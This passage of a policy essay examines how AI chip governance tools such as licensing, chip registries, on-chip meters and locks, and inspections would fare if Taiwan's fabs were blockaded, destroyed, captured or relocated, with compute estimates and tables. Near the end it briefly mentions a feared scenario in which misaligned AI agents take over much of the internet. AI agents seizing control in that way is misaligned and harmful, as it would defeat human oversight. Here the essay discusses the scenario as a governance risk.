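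Others explicitly connect that lead to chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. American companies can use the extra chips to run more experiments and more AI researchers, and to deploy more AI in the economy. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in computing power to innovation and American export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could help China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

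If Taiwan's fabs were lost, a nine-to-one American lead in chips would shrink gradually. If America's stock then stayed the same while China's doubled every year, which is a generous assumption about Chinese manufacturers, the lead would fall to 4.5 to one after a year and 2.25 to one after two. China would draw level after about 3.2 years. The United States could still take the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for to make AI safer, but by the end its lead would be much smaller and hard to restore. Political support for slowing down might collapse well before then.

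### The tools in five futures

The table applies the main tools to five possible futures. The case of captured fabs is unlikely for AI chips, because an invader would probably fail to run the leading-edge lines.

| Tool | Blockade | Fabs destroyed | Captured fabs that run | Settlement under pressure | Production moved to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing at the fab | Weakens: Taiwan ships few chips to license | Weakens: covers only fabs elsewhere | Changes hands: the occupier chooses the customers | Changes hands, perhaps slowly: Taipei could ban compliance with foreign rules | Survives: US officials can enforce it directly |
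| Chip registry | Survives: there are fewer new chips to record | Survives: there are fewer fabs to watch | Weakens: the fabs could make unregistered chips | Weakens: outsiders may not trust the entries | Survives: Washington could check the entries itself |
| Meters and locks inside chips | Weakens: too few new chips arrive to spread them | Weakens: the delay could last for years | Changes hands: the occupier could alter the keys | Weakens: buyers cannot be sure what the fab built | Survives: but other countries may distrust them |
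| Location checks | Survives: firmware can add them to some older chips | Survives: for the same reason | Weakens: new chips could leave them out | Weakens: Taiwan may no longer count as a permitted place | Survives: American fabs could add them to new chips |
| Controls on machines and parts | Survives: but has little immediate effect | Survives: helps decide who can rebuild | Survives: could slowly stop the fabs | Weakens: suppliers' governments may not want to act | Survives: the fabs need the same suppliers |
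| Data-centre reports and cloud checks | Survives: the chips are already installed | Survives: covers most of the chips that remain | Weakens: misses data centres the occupier supplies | Weakens: misses data centres under Beijing's influence | Survives: location of the fabs makes no difference |
| Inspections under a US–China treaty | Weakens: either side could expel inspectors | Weakens: a war would probably end cooperation | Weakens: the occupier could refuse access | Survives: if both governments still want the treaty | Survives: if Washington admits foreign inspectors |

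A settlement could be harder for regulators to deal with than an invasion, because other governments would know at once after an invasion that they could no longer rely on Taiwan's records. After a settlement, TSMC might go on checking customers and registering chips, and its reports would look the same as before. Officials abroad would have to decide when to stop trusting those reports, perhaps without clear evidence that anything had changed. Another company like Sophgo could get its chips if they waited too long, but acting too early would cut off their own companies' supply.

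### If the fabs stopped overnight

If most new AI chips come from Taiwan, a system that governs AI by controlling new chips can lose most of its effect within days of a disruption there. Its defenders can point to suppliers outside Taiwan, to the chips already in data centres, and to the possibility that scarce chips would be easier to track.

ASML is the best-known of those suppliers. Anyone who wants to rebuild leading-edge production needs its EUV machines, so governments could learn from its orders where the new fabs were going. They could also attach conditions to each sale, such as inspections or a registry. But withholding machines works slowly. It has no effect on chips already made, and a working fab could keep running until its parts wore out. It also helps determine which countries can make chips, but not which customers get them.

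High-bandwidth memory could fill some of that gap, because a captured plant would soon run out of it without new deliveries. Memory makers could also report how many stacks each packaging plant received, which would help inspectors estimate how many accelerators it had made. Memory production is still quite concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* measures this with an index that squares each company's percentage market share and adds the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, against 8,100 for advanced packaging and 2,030 for chip-design software. But these suppliers answer to several governments, any of which could refuse to cooperate.

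The case for relying on installed chips is stronger, at least for reporting and inspections. The earlier worked example put the stock outside China at about 51 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and none of it would disappear if Taiwan's fabs closed. Meters and locks built into new chips are another matter, because they need a rapid turnover of hardware. Suppose that every new chip had them from January 2027:

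| Supply outside China | New chips in 2027 | Total stock at the end of 2027 | Share with built-in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 80 million | 131 million | 61% |
| Taiwan's fabs stop | 3.2 million | 54.2 million | 6% |

The figures are in H100-equivalents and assume that nobody retires any chips. If new supply stayed at 3.2 million a year, only about 20% of the stock would have the controls after four years. The estimate that the controls would spread widely within four years therefore depends on normal production. Firmware updates could add location checks to some older chips sooner, but they cannot add a secure meter to a chip built without one.

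The effect of scarcity on tracking is harder to predict. Inspectors would have fewer shipments to follow, and owners would more closely monitor chips they could not replace. But a shortage would also raise prices and make smuggling more profitable. More of the trade would be in used chips, which may never have been registered. Developers might also train models by combining chips in different places. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Such models are small by today's standards, but better methods could make large data centres less important and inspections less useful.

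Reporting, cloud checks and domestic inspections should still work if Taiwan's fabs were suddenly lost, but controls that depend on new hardware would need fabs elsewhere.

### The power that comes with relocation

Moving production to the United States would protect most of these tools from China and bring more of them under one government. Washington needs Taipei's help to investigate customers and seize chips in Taiwan, but it could do both itself in Arizona. It could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government place orders that companies must fill first. Sastry and colleagues mention this law as one possible way to acquire chips for a compute reserve, but they warn that a reserve could give excessive power to its member states or to the officials who run it.

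In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced caps on exports of computing power to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the rule, but CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, says the rule signalled that the United States was "willing and able" to control other countries' access.

US rules already reach TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, so American power over chips does not depend on having fabs in Arizona. On this view, relocation adds little to Washington's power and removes a serious danger. But Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan still have some say in how well the controls work. If fabs, packaging plants and research all moved to the United States, Taiwan's consent in particular would matter much less.

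Companies would also gain or lose influence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which considers the problem from the European Union's perspective, notes that firms can allocate scarce capacity or refuse to serve particular countries. It favours public computing facilities and reciprocal arrangements with trusted partners over self-sufficiency.

Spreading fabs among several allies would be one such arrangement. TSMC's planned 3 nm production in Japan will help, though building a few large sites would probably be cheaper. Governments could also share authority over the chips. Ansari describes a proposal for licences that would need approval from all or most of a defined group of governments, so that no single government could switch off another country's chips. Nobody has worked out the details, including who would belong to the group. Countries that buy chips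 but do not make them would have good reason to ask to join.

Moving the fabs away from China would also deprive it of one of its easiest ways to slow American AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and they list fabs among the possible targets. Data centres would still be vulnerable to cyberattack and sabotage, so the deterrent would not disappear. But the move could also give Beijing the reason to act early that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe.

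### Whether losing chips would make AI safer

People who think AI is advancing too quickly might see a benefit in a long interruption at TSMC. Amodei argues that one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems more reliable and easier to control. A chip shortage would provide some delay without any company having to volunteer. It would affect all of TSMC's AI customers at once, whereas a company that slowed down alone could lose business to competitors. Scher and colleagues want a much longer delay, possibly decades, and their limits would be easier to enforce if there were fewer new chips.

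The delay might come too late, however. In September Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet. Over that period, developers would mostly use chips that they already have or that are in production now. Even if Taiwan were lost, a data centre that already had 50,000 H100s, each running at half its peak speed, would need less than six hours to perform the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues would make the limit for training.

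A shortage would also lack the other parts of a deliberate slowdown, such as the evaluators inside companies and the time set aside for safety work in Amodei's plan. During a war, governments might want AI for military use as soon as possible, and companies could cut safety research to save chips for products. The United States and China would find it much harder to agree on limits or inspections. As the American lead shrank, each side would have more reason to fear that caution would let the other get ahead.

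Developers would continue to research more efficient methods, and a chip shortage would give them a stronger reason to do so. They might then need fewer operations to build a dangerous system, which would make the treaty's limits outdated. If the fabs later reopened, companies could combine the better methods with a sudden increase in hardware, and progress could be faster than before the interruption.

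Which effect is larger and how long the delay lasts both depend mainly on how much more computing power dangerous AI would require. If existing data centres are enough, developers would be building such systems during a conflict.
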